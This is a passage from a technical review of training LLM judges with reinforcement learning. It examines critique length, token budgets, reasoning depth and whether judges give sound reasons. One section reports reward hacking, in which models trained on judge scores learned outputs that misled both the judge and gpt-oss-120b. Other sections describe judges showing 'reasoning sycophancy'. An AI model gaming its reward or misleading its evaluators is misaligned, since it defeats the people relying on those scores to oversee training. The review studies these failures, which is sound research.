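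That second reason suggests that the length at which a run begins is a better predictor of how length will change. Chen and colleagues' warm-start judge, the fiction judge and the code model had all learned from reasoning examples before GRPO, and their outputs all became shorter at first. In the runs that began with short critiques, length grew or stayed level. Fine-tuning may teach a model to copy the length of its examples whether or not the text is useful, and reinforcement learning may then remove some of the excess. The excess could also affect accuracy. In *MR. Judge* (2025), which covers judges of images and text, reinforcement learning after such fine-tuning brought only marginal gains until the developers limited response length.

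The warm-started critiques of Chen and colleagues later grew again, which their starting length doesn't explain. *GeometryZero* (2025) found a related pattern in models that solve geometry problems. Under GRPO, the responses of its 7-billion-parameter model lengthened quickly, shortened, and then lengthened again. The researchers think the model dropped redundant text as it learned to earn the accuracy reward. The responses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model did not lengthen again under GRPO, which they attribute to its limited capacity for more thorough reasoning. Judges could likewise drop padding early in training and add useful checks later, but nobody has established that the text removed first differs in kind from the text added later.

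Chen and colleagues' two runs use the same model, so they would be the best test of the starting point, except that only the cold-start run rewarded format. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because once every critique in a group has the right format, they all receive the same point, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A format point could affect length early in training, or again if critiques begin to run out of tokens, but it wouldn't easily produce steady growth in between.

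The loss may matter more. Xu and colleagues published a loss that divides by length, and their critiques grew longer. Zhuang and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained with objectives that, as published, treat each output as a whole and don't divide by length, and their outputs stayed about the same length or got shorter. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that dividing by length inflates it. But the support is weak, because the three runs also differ in task, model and reward, and the software may not have implemented the published formulas exactly.

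Whitehouse and colleagues also penalised drift from the reference model more heavily, using a coefficient of 0.01 for their 8-billion-parameter judge, a hundred times the coefficient of Xu and colleagues. A stronger penalty keeps the judge closer to its original behaviour, including its original critique length, which might help explain why Whitehouse and colleagues' curves levelled off. They also trained a version without the penalty, which was about as accurate on most benchmarks, but they don't compare its critique length with that of the main judge.

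Results from another field show that the reward can determine whether responses grow or shrink during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three versions of training for a model that answers questions about audio. With plain GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, response length fell almost to zero, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned to answer without reasoning. When they added a reward for the quality of the reasoning steps but no length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. With both the added reward and a length penalty, length stayed within a narrow range. Rewarding only correct answers evidently doesn't always lengthen reasoning.

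Starting length is the best single predictor of how critique length changes among these runs, and task difficulty probably affects whether short critiques grow. Neither effect has been tested cleanly. A clean test would train the same model on the same pairs, with the same reward and loss, once from a short starting length and once from a long one, and then repeat the comparison on easier pairs.

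### What an average from one run leaves out

The average length of critiques can rise even if most of them stay the same length. Suppose a judge is right 70 percent of the time and all its critiques start at 300 tokens. If the wrong ones grow to 800 tokens and the correct ones don't change, the average rises to 450. That is a 50 percent increase, about what Xu and colleagues observed, and none of the added length would have contributed to a correct verdict. *RL in Name Only* argues that growth concentrated in incorrect responses is often mistaken for a model learning to reason.

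Most of the curves also come from single runs. Sampling is random and training can be unstable, so a second run with the same settings might produce a different curve, particularly near a collapse like the one in Chen and colleagues' cold-start run. The closest thing to a repeated run is Whitehouse and colleagues' set of pairwise judges, which share a starting model and training pairs but differ in whether they output a verdict, scores or both. Most of them settled near 500 tokens, and on JudgeBench the three formats scored between 41.4 and 42.0. This is some evidence that repeated runs with the same model and training would settle at a similar length, at least in this set-up.

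The published curves may not be typical of judge training. Lengthening is a well-known feature of DeepSeek-R1's training, so teams have a reason to plot it when their own judge shows it, and might leave the graph out when critiques stay the same length. Zhuang and colleagues did publish a level curve. Xu and colleagues trained a second judge from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which improved from 38.9 to 52.3 percent on JudgeBench, a larger gain than their main judge made. They show no length curve for it, so readers can't use that run to check whether length and accuracy rise together.

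Two small experiments changed length more deliberately, and accuracy fell in both. *JudgeLRM* added a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens and a penalty of 1 for reaching the token limit, and results dropped by about 3 percent. Under GRPO, the bonus has an effect only when some critiques of a pair exceed 120 tokens and others don't, so the experiment tests a slight lengthening of short critiques. In a preliminary experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues added a bonus for less predictable text. The critiques became longer and more repetitive, and scores fell on all six test sets, including from 42.0 to 39.4 on JudgeBench and from 85.7 to 84.1 on RewardBench.

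Both results are evidence against the idea that any additional text helps. Neither isolates the effect of length, because the first bonus rewards length whether or not the verdict is right, and the second makes the judge's wording more random as well as longer. Extra text that a judge adds because it led to correct verdicts could be more useful. A fairer test would vary how much a judge may write and keep the reward the same, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained judges under token limits from 512 to 8,192.

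## Tests that fix the judge's token budget

The runs with different token limits are the best evidence so far that a judge benefits from being allowed to write more. Chen and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long reasoning examples and trained it as a judge five times with GRPO. The data and settings stayed the same, but the token limit was 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192. Each judge had the same limit in testing as in training. In their plot, average accuracy on the reward-model benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB rose clearly with the limit. For scale, their released judge built on the same model averages 79.6 percent on the three benchmarks.

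Training and testing a judge under the same token limit is fairer than training it with a generous limit and then cutting it short in the test. A critique that runs out of tokens gets a reward of −1, the same as one with a wrong verdict, so training at 512 tokens favors critiques that finish within the limit.

### Whether short critiques fail or just don't finish

The trend could still come from unfinished critiques rather than from short critiques that lead to worse verdicts. The starting model had learned to write at length before it became a judge, and an RM-R1 judge of the same size averages about 1,600 tokens on JudgeBench, three times the smallest limit. Suppose a judge is right 80 percent of the time when it finishes, but a quarter of its critiques run out of tokens. If a missing verdict counts as an error, its overall accuracy is 60 percent.

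Reinforcement learning at the short limit should correct this, but perhaps slowly. If only 2 percent of critiques finish within 512 tokens and pick the right answer, 87 percent of groups of seven contain no success and give GRPO no signal. Training on the other groups does favor short critiques, so the judge may adapt if the run is long enough.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges with a budget of 10 tokens. Three of the models always think before answering, and they used up the budget before giving a verdict. The paper left them out of the comparison because their scores would not have shown how well they judge with short answers.

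Chen and colleagues' result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of critiques lacked a verdict at each limit. It would also help to make the judge give a verdict when it runs out of tokens, or to repeat the runs with an instruction-tuned model whose critiques start short. Unfinished critiques should affect accuracy least at the highest limits, so a gain between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens would be better evidence that long critiques help than a gain between 512 and 1,024. Even then, the limits alone can't give the accuracy gained per added token, because many critiques may end well before the limit. If a judge averages 1,600 tokens, for example, doubling a limit of 4,096 affects only its longest critiques.

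Chen and colleagues also compared judges that write critiques with judges that output only a verdict, in a way that avoids this problem. They fine-tuned one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the verdicts alone for about 9,000 pairs, and another on verdicts preceded by reasoning from stronger models. The copy that reasons scored 0.2 points higher on RewardBench, 1.5 higher on RM-Bench and 5.1 higher on RMB. Running out of tokens can't explain these gaps, because it could only hurt the copy that reasons. But three quarters of the combined gain comes from RMB, and the gain on RewardBench could easily be due to chance.

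With the full training data, the gaps grew to 0.5, 3.7 and 7.1 points. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well, because only the judge that reasons went through reinforcement learning.

### Long and short examples to learn from

A developer can also change the length of a judge's critiques through its training examples. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the critiques of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from hundreds of tokens to thousands. They had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judge each of 10,000 pairs ten times. They dropped the pairs on which all ten verdicts were wrong and kept the longest correct critique for each of the rest, which left about 6,000 examples. They fine-tuned the judge on these, then trained it using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one.

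A comparison judge trained on the same pairs learned from the short explanation that QwQ gives after its thinking. The table shows accuracy in percent, with average length in tokens in parentheses. The HelpSteer2 pairs come from the same collection as the training data, and the HelpSteer3 pairs are similar but more varied.

| Test set | Short critiques | Long critiques, before GRPO | Long critiques, after GRPO |
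|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 76.1 (383) | 74.9 (1,336) | 81.5 (1,019) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 72.0 (411) | 71.5 (1,588) | 73.3 (1,125) |
| RewardBench | 78.3 (453) | 85.4 (2,267) | 86.4 (1,423) |
| RM-Bench | 67.5 (401) | 75.2 (3,229) | 75.1 (1,799) |

Comparing the first two columns of results is the fairest test of length, since neither judge had yet been through reinforcement learning. The long examples raised accuracy by 7.2 points on RewardBench and 7.7 on RM-Bench, or about 0.4 and 0.3 points per hundred added tokens. They lowered it slightly on the two HelpSteer sets. Long critiques therefore helped on unfamiliar benchmarks and made little difference on pairs like those in training.

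The benefit of length also varied by task. After GRPO, the long judge led the short one by 15.8 points in RewardBench's hard-chat category and by 12.0 in reasoning, but by only 0.6 in ordinary chat and 1.2 in safety. On RM-Bench, it led by 13.9 points in mathematics and 2.6 in code. The long judge was right on only 54.7 percent of the code comparisons.

Another of their judges learned from explanations that people had written for the same pairs, and its critiques averaged about 100 tokens. On HelpSteer2 it scored 81.0, almost the same as the finished long judge, whose critiques were ten times as long. On RewardBench it scored 80.8, higher than the judge that learned from QwQ's short explanations, and it used a quarter of the tokens. So what a judge learns to write can matter more than how much it writes, at least for critiques of a few hundred tokens or less.

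Hong and colleagues also had the short judge write sixteen critiques per pair, about 6,300 tokens in all, and took a vote. This raised its accuracy on RM-Bench from 67.5 to 68.6 percent. A single long critique reached 75.1 percent with fewer than a third of the tokens. Voting can't catch an error if all sixteen critiques tend to miss it.

Another judge received the same training as the long judge, but with the shortest correct critique for each pair instead of the longest. The judge that learned from the longest critiques wrote more and was more accurate on every test set. This is close to a direct test of length, because the teacher, pairs and starting model were the same, and choosing between critiques of the same pair keeps difficulty equal. The long and short critiques could still differ in more than length. The teacher's longest correct attempt may be one in which it questioned and revised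 its first answer, and the judge could benefit from learning to do that.

Reinforcement learning then made the critiques shorter. Their length fell by 37 percent on RewardBench and 44 percent on RM-Bench, while accuracy rose by 0.9 points on one and fell by 0.1 on the other. On HelpSteer2, length fell by 24 percent and accuracy rose by 6.7 points. A second version of the judge, which also rates how strongly it prefers an answer, showed the same pattern on all four sets. Hong and colleagues say that the judge had learned to copy redundant steps from the teacher's critiques, and that GRPO then trimmed them. This fits the other runs where judges began with long critiques, and the published loss here doesn't divide by length either.

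### Quick verdicts with a reference answer

*SLMJURY* has the clearest cases of a judge getting worse with a larger token budget. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 13 of them at budgets of both 10 and 8,192 tokens. None of these models had any fine-tuning as a judge, by reinforcement learning or otherwise. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and classified the solution as correct or incorrect. A program had already determined the true label by comparing final answers.

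The table gives accuracy for five of the judges on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school math problems, and on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

| Judge | GSM-Plus, 10 tokens | GSM-Plus, 8,192 tokens | WinoGrande, 10 tokens | WinoGrande, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.01 | 85.50 | 58.52 | 65.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.74 | 91.59 | 71.43 | 94.55 |
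| Qwen3-8B | 94.45 | 90.04 | 93.84 | 94.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.43 | 89.67 | 91.55 | 75.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.61 | 67.47 | 48.62 | 70.52 |

Laddha and colleagues attribute the split to the kind of task. On a mathematics problem, the judge only has to match a number or formula against the reference, so reasoning helps little. It can also cause errors. Qwen2.5-3B's extra errors on GSM-Plus were mostly on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the result, a failure the paper calls "reasoning sycophancy". On WinoGrande, they argue, working out what the pronoun refers to takes several steps that don't fit in 10 tokens.

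That account of WinoGrande is incomplete, because the judge had the correct answer there too and could in principle have matched it. Perhaps an option label alone is harder to use as a reference than the worked solutions the judges received for the mathematics problems. The judges also don't divide very neatly by task. Eight of 13 did better with the quick verdict on mathematics, and eight of 13 did better with reasoning on general questions. If each judge were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that favorable to the explanation would occur about 29 percent of the time in each group of tasks.

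A judge's accuracy without reasoning is a better predictor of the effect. On GSM-Plus, all five judges that scored below 90 percent with 10 tokens improved with 8,192, while seven of the eight that scored above 93 percent got worse. On WinoGrande, all six judges that started below 80 percent gained at least 7 points. The other seven ranged from a 4.5-point gain to a 16-point loss, for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B was already right 94 percent of the time with 10 tokens, so Qwen3-4B's 23-point gain reflects its unusually low starting accuracy as well as good reasoning.

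The two settings also differ in more than length. The quick prompt instructs the judge to look only at the final answer, which is exactly what the program checks, while the other prompt instructs it to reason step by step. Some of the loss on mathematics may come from this difference in instructions. The Qwen3 judges also sampled words more randomly when they reasoned. Laddha and colleagues tested no budgets between 10 and 8,192 tokens, which they list as a limitation, so a few hundred tokens might have been enough for most of the gains on WinoGrande or might have avoided most of the losses on GSM-Plus.

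In two tests of open-ended scoring, reasoning brought a judge's scores closer to those of much larger models but not to human ratings. The tests compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further to always think before answering. On 80 conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the larger models' scores, compared with 0.22 for Phi-4. On 1,600 summaries rated by people, Phi-4 was slightly ahead, at 0.52 to 0.48.

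### Thinking without a reference answer

A judge in reinforcement learning usually has no reference answer, so it may have to solve the problem itself. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models without reference answers, with thinking mode on and off. They used the same prompt in both modes and showed each RewardBench pair in both orders. Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every size, from 52 to 62 percent for the smallest model, 68 to 78 for the next and 79 to 90 for the largest.

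The figures for the largest model, Qwen3-4B, show where the gain came from. In the middle column, the prompt also includes an answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but thinking is still off.

| Category | No thinking | No thinking, with a reference | Thinking | Computing with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 1.5 times |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 70.3 | 78.8 | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 1.5 times |
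| Reasoning | 77.1 | 85.7 | 96.1 | 2.5 times |

Thinking added 19 points in the reasoning category, but in *SLMJURY* the same model lost 6 points on GSM-Plus when it reasoned. The reference answer probably explains much of the difference. In the table, adding a reference answer to the prompt gives the judge nearly half of the reasoning-category gain without any thinking, which suggests that the judge thinks partly to produce an answer for comparison. When the prompt already includes a good reference, the judge doesn't need to produce its own, and the extra text gives it more chances to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

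Safety is the exception, with thinking adding less than half a point for the two smaller models and 3.5 points for Qwen3-4B. A rubric that spelled out what counts as a proper refusal brought Qwen3-4B to 95.3 percent with thinking off, using 1.3 times the original compute. A clear standard seems to help the judge more than thinking does on these pairs.

Thinking also made verdicts more consistent. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders 83 percent of the time without thinking and 91 percent with it. For reasoning pairs, consistency rose from 76 to 96 percent. So longer critiques may well reduce order effects, although this test, too, compared some reasoning with none.

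The increase in computing is surprisingly small, presumably because the count includes reading the question and both answers, which the judge does in either mode. As in *Think-RM*, voting among several quick verdicts was a poor substitute for longer reasoning. It tripled the computing and raised Jayarao and colleagues' average for Qwen3-4B by 0.9 points.

### Models trained on the judges' scores

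Accuracy on labelled pairs matters less than what happens when a judge supplies rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proposed Dr. GRPO, tested judges in that role in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of correctness. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models to give the same scores.

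One kind of judge learned to output only the score, while the other first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning as well and was then trained with GRPO. The GRPO reward falls with the square of the error, so a score that is off by 3 still gets 0.89 out of 1, while an invalid output gets −1. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO helped mainly by teaching the judge to finish its output in the correct format. Before GRPO, 5 to 10 percent of outputs were badly formed, including some that never stopped, and afterwards fewer than 1 percent were. The improvement in the runs with token limits may also come mostly from finishing properly.

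Researchers set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high effort to vary the length of its reasoning, then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of examples. The three judges averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of thinking, respectively. Their agreement with the large model was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Agreement rose by 3.9 points per hundred added tokens from low to medium effort, but by only 0.4 from medium to high.

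The comparison favors high effort in one respect. The labels came from gpt-oss-120b at high effort, so the high-effort judge imitated the reasoning that had produced them. The low-effort judge also had fewer examples, 125,000 instead of about 165,000, because Liu and colleagues kept only those where low and high effort gave the same score.

They then used the judges to train three other models with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. With judges that don't reason, the models learned to get nearly perfect scores from the judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of improving. Using larger judges delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With high-effort reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to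 1,000 steps. The low-effort judge led to worse reward hacking than the medium-effort one, and on average neither matched the high-effort judge.

The models earned these high scores with outputs that misled both gpt-oss-120b and the smaller judge, so the scores don't mean that their answers were better. The experiment shows that longer reasoning made the smaller judge match gpt-oss-120b more closely during training, including in its weaknesses.

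Length may not be the reason. Judges that reasoned but were trained only with reinforcement learning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, also led to reward hacking. An 8-billion-parameter judge of this kind reached an agreement of 86.0, the same as the medium-effort judge, though Liu and colleagues don't report the length of its reasoning. Agreement alone is also a poor guide to whether a judge will lead to reward hacking. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason reached 89.7 when given rubrics from gpt-oss-120b, slightly above the high-effort judge, and models trained on its scores still hacked the reward.

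Hong and colleagues also trained models with their judges, and the advantage of longer critiques depended on whether the results were corrected for answer length. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the model trained with the long judge won 47 percent of comparisons. The model trained with the judge that learned from QwQ's short explanations and voted four times per pair won 41 percent. But the long judge's model wrote answers that were 18 percent longer, and after a standard length correction both models won about 32 percent. A large difference between the models would have been surprising, because the two judges were about equally accurate on the kind of prompts used in this training, at 65.0 and 64.4 percent.

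### A larger budget and growth during training

Most of these experiments test whether a judge does better with a larger budget, and on the whole it does. The gain is largest when the judge goes from no reasoning to some, and when it has to solve a problem without a reference answer. Jayarao and colleagues show this most clearly, and *Think-RM* extends the result to judges that already reason by comparing the longest examples with the shortest. Liu and colleagues' results at three levels of effort suggest that additional tokens help much less after the first few hundred. *SLMJURY* shows that a larger budget can also make a judge worse, particularly when a quick check against a reference is already reliable.

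These experiments provide much less evidence about whether the length a judge adds during reinforcement learning improves its verdicts. Neither Laddha and colleagues nor Jayarao and colleagues trained their judges. Liu and colleagues set the length through the examples, before reinforcement learning began. Chen and colleagues did use reinforcement learning at every limit, but their starting model already wrote at length, so a low limit mostly tested how well it could judge with fewer tokens. Hong and colleagues report length and accuracy before and after GRPO, and their judge wrote less after training while its accuracy held or improved.

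The critiques from Xu and colleagues' judge grew by an estimated 90 tokens on JudgeBench. We can't infer what those 90 tokens did from the benefit of thousands of tokens of reasoning learned from a stronger model. A direct test would train their judge twice on the same pairs, once freely and once with its average length held near the starting value, and make sure that critiques in both runs still reach a verdict. If both judges ended up equally accurate, the growth would have been unnecessary.

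## What the extra text contains

Researchers have to examine a judge's critiques to learn what the extra tokens contain, because token counts measure only length. Accounts of judge training often give only a few selected examples of these critiques.

Whitehouse and colleagues describe four kinds of reasoning in their trained judges' critiques, most of which settled near 500 tokens. The judge lists criteria for a good answer, writes a reference answer, rechecks whether the answers it is judging are correct, and compares them. The paper gives examples of each kind but no counts, so we don't know how common each one is or whether any became more common during training.

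The judge's prompt asks for criteria, a detailed comparison and, where it would help, a reference answer, so an untrained judge that followed the prompt would write all three. The prompt doesn't ask for re-evaluation, so that is the most likely of the four to have come from the reward, though an untrained Llama model may re-evaluate answers too.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a prompt that has the judge write a plan and then carry it out without copying the plan. They say the simpler prompt tended to produce richer reasoning. If so, the richer reasoning made little difference to accuracy on RewardBench, which was 85.7 percent with the simpler prompt and 85.8 percent with the planning prompt.

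A quick reader might label two very different kinds of passage "re-evaluation". In the number-base question, the judge could put b = 49 back into the original numerals, get 56 and 448, and confirm that 448 is 8 times 56. This checks answer B without repeating the algebra, so it could expose a mistake. Or the judge could write once more that A stopped at the first base while B found both, which is redundant re-checking.

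The value of a second check depends on whether it can find errors the first one missed. Suppose the first check finds a decisive error 60 percent of the time. A second check that is equally reliable and fails independently raises the total to 84 percent, while one that repeats the same steps leaves it at 60. Most second checks probably fall in between, because the same model performs both checks and tends to miss the same things.

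### More criteria or a worked solution

A judge can also write more by adding a different kind of content. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes breadth (covering more criteria) from depth (solving the task before judging the answers).

In the Mix-GRM study, DeepSeek-V3 wrote critiques for about 9,000 pairs, and the researchers broke each critique into units of one criterion and one judgment. For a breadth example, they merged the units of two independent critiques and removed duplicates. For a depth example, the model first solved the task, then reassessed up to three criteria in light of its solution. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on breadth examples, one on depth examples and one on the original unstructured critiques. They fine-tuned a fourth copy, Mix-GRM, on breadth examples for matters of preference and depth examples for questions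 with a correct answer. They then trained all four using GRPO with a verdict reward on about 21,000 other pairs.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Judge | Preference, before GRPO | Correctness, before GRPO | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO | Overall, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 71.3 |
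| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| Mixture | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 | 75.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, breadth improved judgments of preference but worsened judgments of correctness, while depth did the reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a question asks which chemical reaction is most likely. The breadth judge praises the wrong answer for analyzing all the options and for its informative detail, which are nearly the same point. The depth judge works out the reaction and picks the right answer. In another example, a user asks a question in Japanese and one of the answers is in English. The breadth judge catches the mismatch, but the depth judge focuses on the content and misses it.

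The division is less neat than the averages suggest. Depth lowered preference accuracy by 10.4 points on the RMB benchmark but raised it by 7.3 on RM-Bench. After reinforcement learning, the depth judge matched the breadth judge on preference and led it by 6.2 points on correctness, so solving the task first may be useful quite generally. The breadth judge gained only 1.3 points on correctness during GRPO, compared with 4.2 for the unstructured judge, possibly because GRPO can reinforce only what a judge already writes at least occasionally, and a judge trained to list criteria rarely works out a solution.

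Length doesn't explain these differences. The breadth judge wrote the longest critiques, averaging 824 tokens against 731 for the mixture and 702 for the depth judge, but it was the least accurate, below even the unstructured judge. Zhang and colleagues don't report the length of the unstructured judge's critiques. They were probably shorter, because its training critiques came from one pass of reasoning while the others drew on about two, so some of the mixture's 3-point lead over it could come from length.

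More criteria can help if they are the right ones. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of merged critiques from two to four, accuracy rose with each addition. But keeping only the ten most frequent criteria worked better than keeping them all. Criteria that appeared in few of the critiques seem to have added more noise than information.

### What reinforcement learning did to the choice

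The mixed judge had to work out which kind of critique suited each pair. After fine-tuning on examples that all used the matching kind, it did so 73 percent of the time. This rose to 95 percent after GRPO, even though the reward depended only on the verdict.

Selection among critiques of the same mathematics pair can produce this shift if critiques that solve the problem are right more often than those that only list criteria. But Zhang and colleagues classified the critiques partly by counting criteria and looking for set phrases, so the 95 percent describes the form of the critiques and could include some in which the judge says it will solve the problem and then solves it badly.

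A change like this may not show up in a length curve. For example, if breadth critiques have 824 tokens and depth critiques have 702, a rise in the match rate from 73 to 95 percent increases the average from 791 to 818 tokens on preference pairs and reduces it from 735 to 708 on correctness pairs. With equal numbers of the two kinds of pairs, the overall average stays at 763. The level curve for the search reranker therefore does not rule out a large change in what the model writes.

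Mix-GRM's critiques became somewhat longer, from an average of 648 tokens in its fine-tuning examples to 725 in the critiques it sampled during GRPO, though the two sets cover different pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning increased both the number of criteria and the length of each judgment. This is one of the few measurements of what a judge adds during training. It suggests that the growth wasn't all repetition, but it doesn't show whether the added judgments were sound.

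### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

*R-Align*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues, measures how often a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. In its example, a user who froze during a presentation wants comfort. The judge correctly prefers a kind reply to a clinical one, but only because the kind reply uses bullet points.

For each pair, Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation of why the better answer is better. It used human annotators' comments for HelpSteer3, but had only the correct label for the other two test sets. It then picked out the decisive points in the reference and checked whether the judge's critique named them. Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts whose critiques fail this check.

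The judges were Qwen3 models of two sizes, trained with PPO and a verdict reward. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench, and PPE-Preference contains human choices between chatbot answers. All figures are percentages.

| Judge and test set | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Spurious correctness, before | Spurious correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 40.0 | 46.9 |
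| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 20.1 | 29.0 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.7 | 36.9 | 45.7 |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 45.8 | 44.6 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 | 89.2 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 | 63.7 | 45.2 | 47.4 |

The larger judge became slightly more accurate, but the reasons it gave became clearly worse. The smaller judge's reasons hardly changed. Either result can occur because the reward depends only on the verdict.

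Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and did the marking, so the measure may partly capture how closely a judge's reasons resemble Gemini's. When Gemini-3-Pro was the judge, its spurious correctness was 1.6 to 5.6 percent, the lowest of any model tested. However, Lai and colleagues validated its marking against human annotators.

Extra text often lowers spurious correctness, as one would expect, since a longer critique has more chances to mention the decisive point. Thinking versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model all had lower rates than the non-thinking versions, but thinking raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate on all three test sets. Two of Chen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judges also went against the expected pattern. On HelpSteer3, the judge built on a model that tends to reason at length gave unsound reasons for 50.7 percent of its right verdicts, compared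 with 32.9 percent for the one built on an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

### Whether sound reasons matter in later training

Lai and colleagues also used the judges to train an 8-billion-parameter model on general prompts. The model kept improving when trained with an untuned Qwen3-14B judge. When trained with RRM-32B, a specialized judge with nearly the same accuracy, it got worse even as its reward rose. Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 40 percent for Qwen3-14B and 59 percent for RRM-32B.

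Across the judges tested, verdict accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained models' average scores, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the test set. The share of pairs for which a judge gave both the right verdict and a sound reason correlated with those scores at 0.92 to 0.96.

Much of that difference comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the other six judges' published scores are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still correlates more strongly, but six judges are too few to establish the gap. The stricter measure also fails to predict the effect of training on verdicts alone. At 14 billion parameters, that training made the judge's reasons worse, but the model trained with the judge scored slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1.

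Changing the reward gives better evidence. When Lai and colleagues rewarded a verdict only if its reason also passed the check, the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell to 29.2 percent. Its accuracy was 76.3 percent, and the model trained with this judge scored 61.7.

### Checking critiques point by point

A single pass or fail says little about how much of a critique is useful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, check critiques in more detail. They are a different team from the one that trained the fiction judge. Using human critiques as a guide, they train a model to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second model marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. With m, u and e as the numbers of points in these categories, the critique's score is

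2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose there are five key points, and a critique covers three, misses one and misstates one. Its score is 6/9, or 0.67. Adding a paragraph that correctly covers the missing point raises the score to 0.80, and adding one that gets that point wrong lowers it to 0.60. Another paragraph about the three points already covered doesn't change the score, and neither does a false claim that concerns none of the five points.

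The judge earns a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus that depends on this score. Li and colleagues compared the critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, using GPT-5.5 to assess agreement. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge trained with the bonus, 17.1 percent of correct verdicts came with a critique that largely disagreed with the human's core arguments. Without the bonus, the share was 25.8 percent.

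On pairs that every compared judge got right, agreement with the human critiques rose from 15.0 to 19.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Even 19.4 is low, though this may be partly because an annotator who mentions only one decisive flaw might still agree that there are others.

Li and colleagues also compared a 4-billion-parameter judge with judges trained by other methods. Its critiques were similar in average length but agreed better with the human critiques, and other models improved their answers more when they used them to revise. A judge can therefore put more substance into the same number of tokens, which makes length a poor measure of substance, although a longer critique might contain still more.

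### Stopping the reasoning at successive points

A researcher can measure a critique's substance by the points it covers or by each passage's effect on the verdict. To measure the effect, the researcher can cut a finished critique at successive points, have the judge give a verdict from each partial text, and find where the verdict stops changing. Any two partial texts share the same opening, so a difference between their verdicts comes from the extra text in the longer one or from random sampling.

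Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, used a version of this method on six reasoning models. Each model wrote 16 chains of reasoning for each problem in mathematics, science and coding. The researchers cut each chain into steps of roughly 256 tokens, sampled 16 answers at every cut, and found the earliest point at which accuracy was highest. Depending on the model, 41.1 to 74.4 percent of the reasoning tokens came after this point, and final accuracy was 5.64 to 13.40 percentage points below the peak.

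The first range can include text that isn't redundant, because text after the peak may overturn a correct answer rather than repeat it. If a model never finds the right answer, its accuracy is zero at every cut, so the earliest peak is before the first word. All of its reasoning then counts as coming after the peak, even though the model never had a correct answer to repeat.

The fall in accuracy is also partly an artifact of picking the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose a model's true chance of answering correctly is 50 percent at each of 32 cuts, which is roughly the average number of cuts here. With 16 answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy would be about 75 percent, so accuracy would appear to fall by about 25 points even though the true chance stayed the same. The bias is small on questions that a model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

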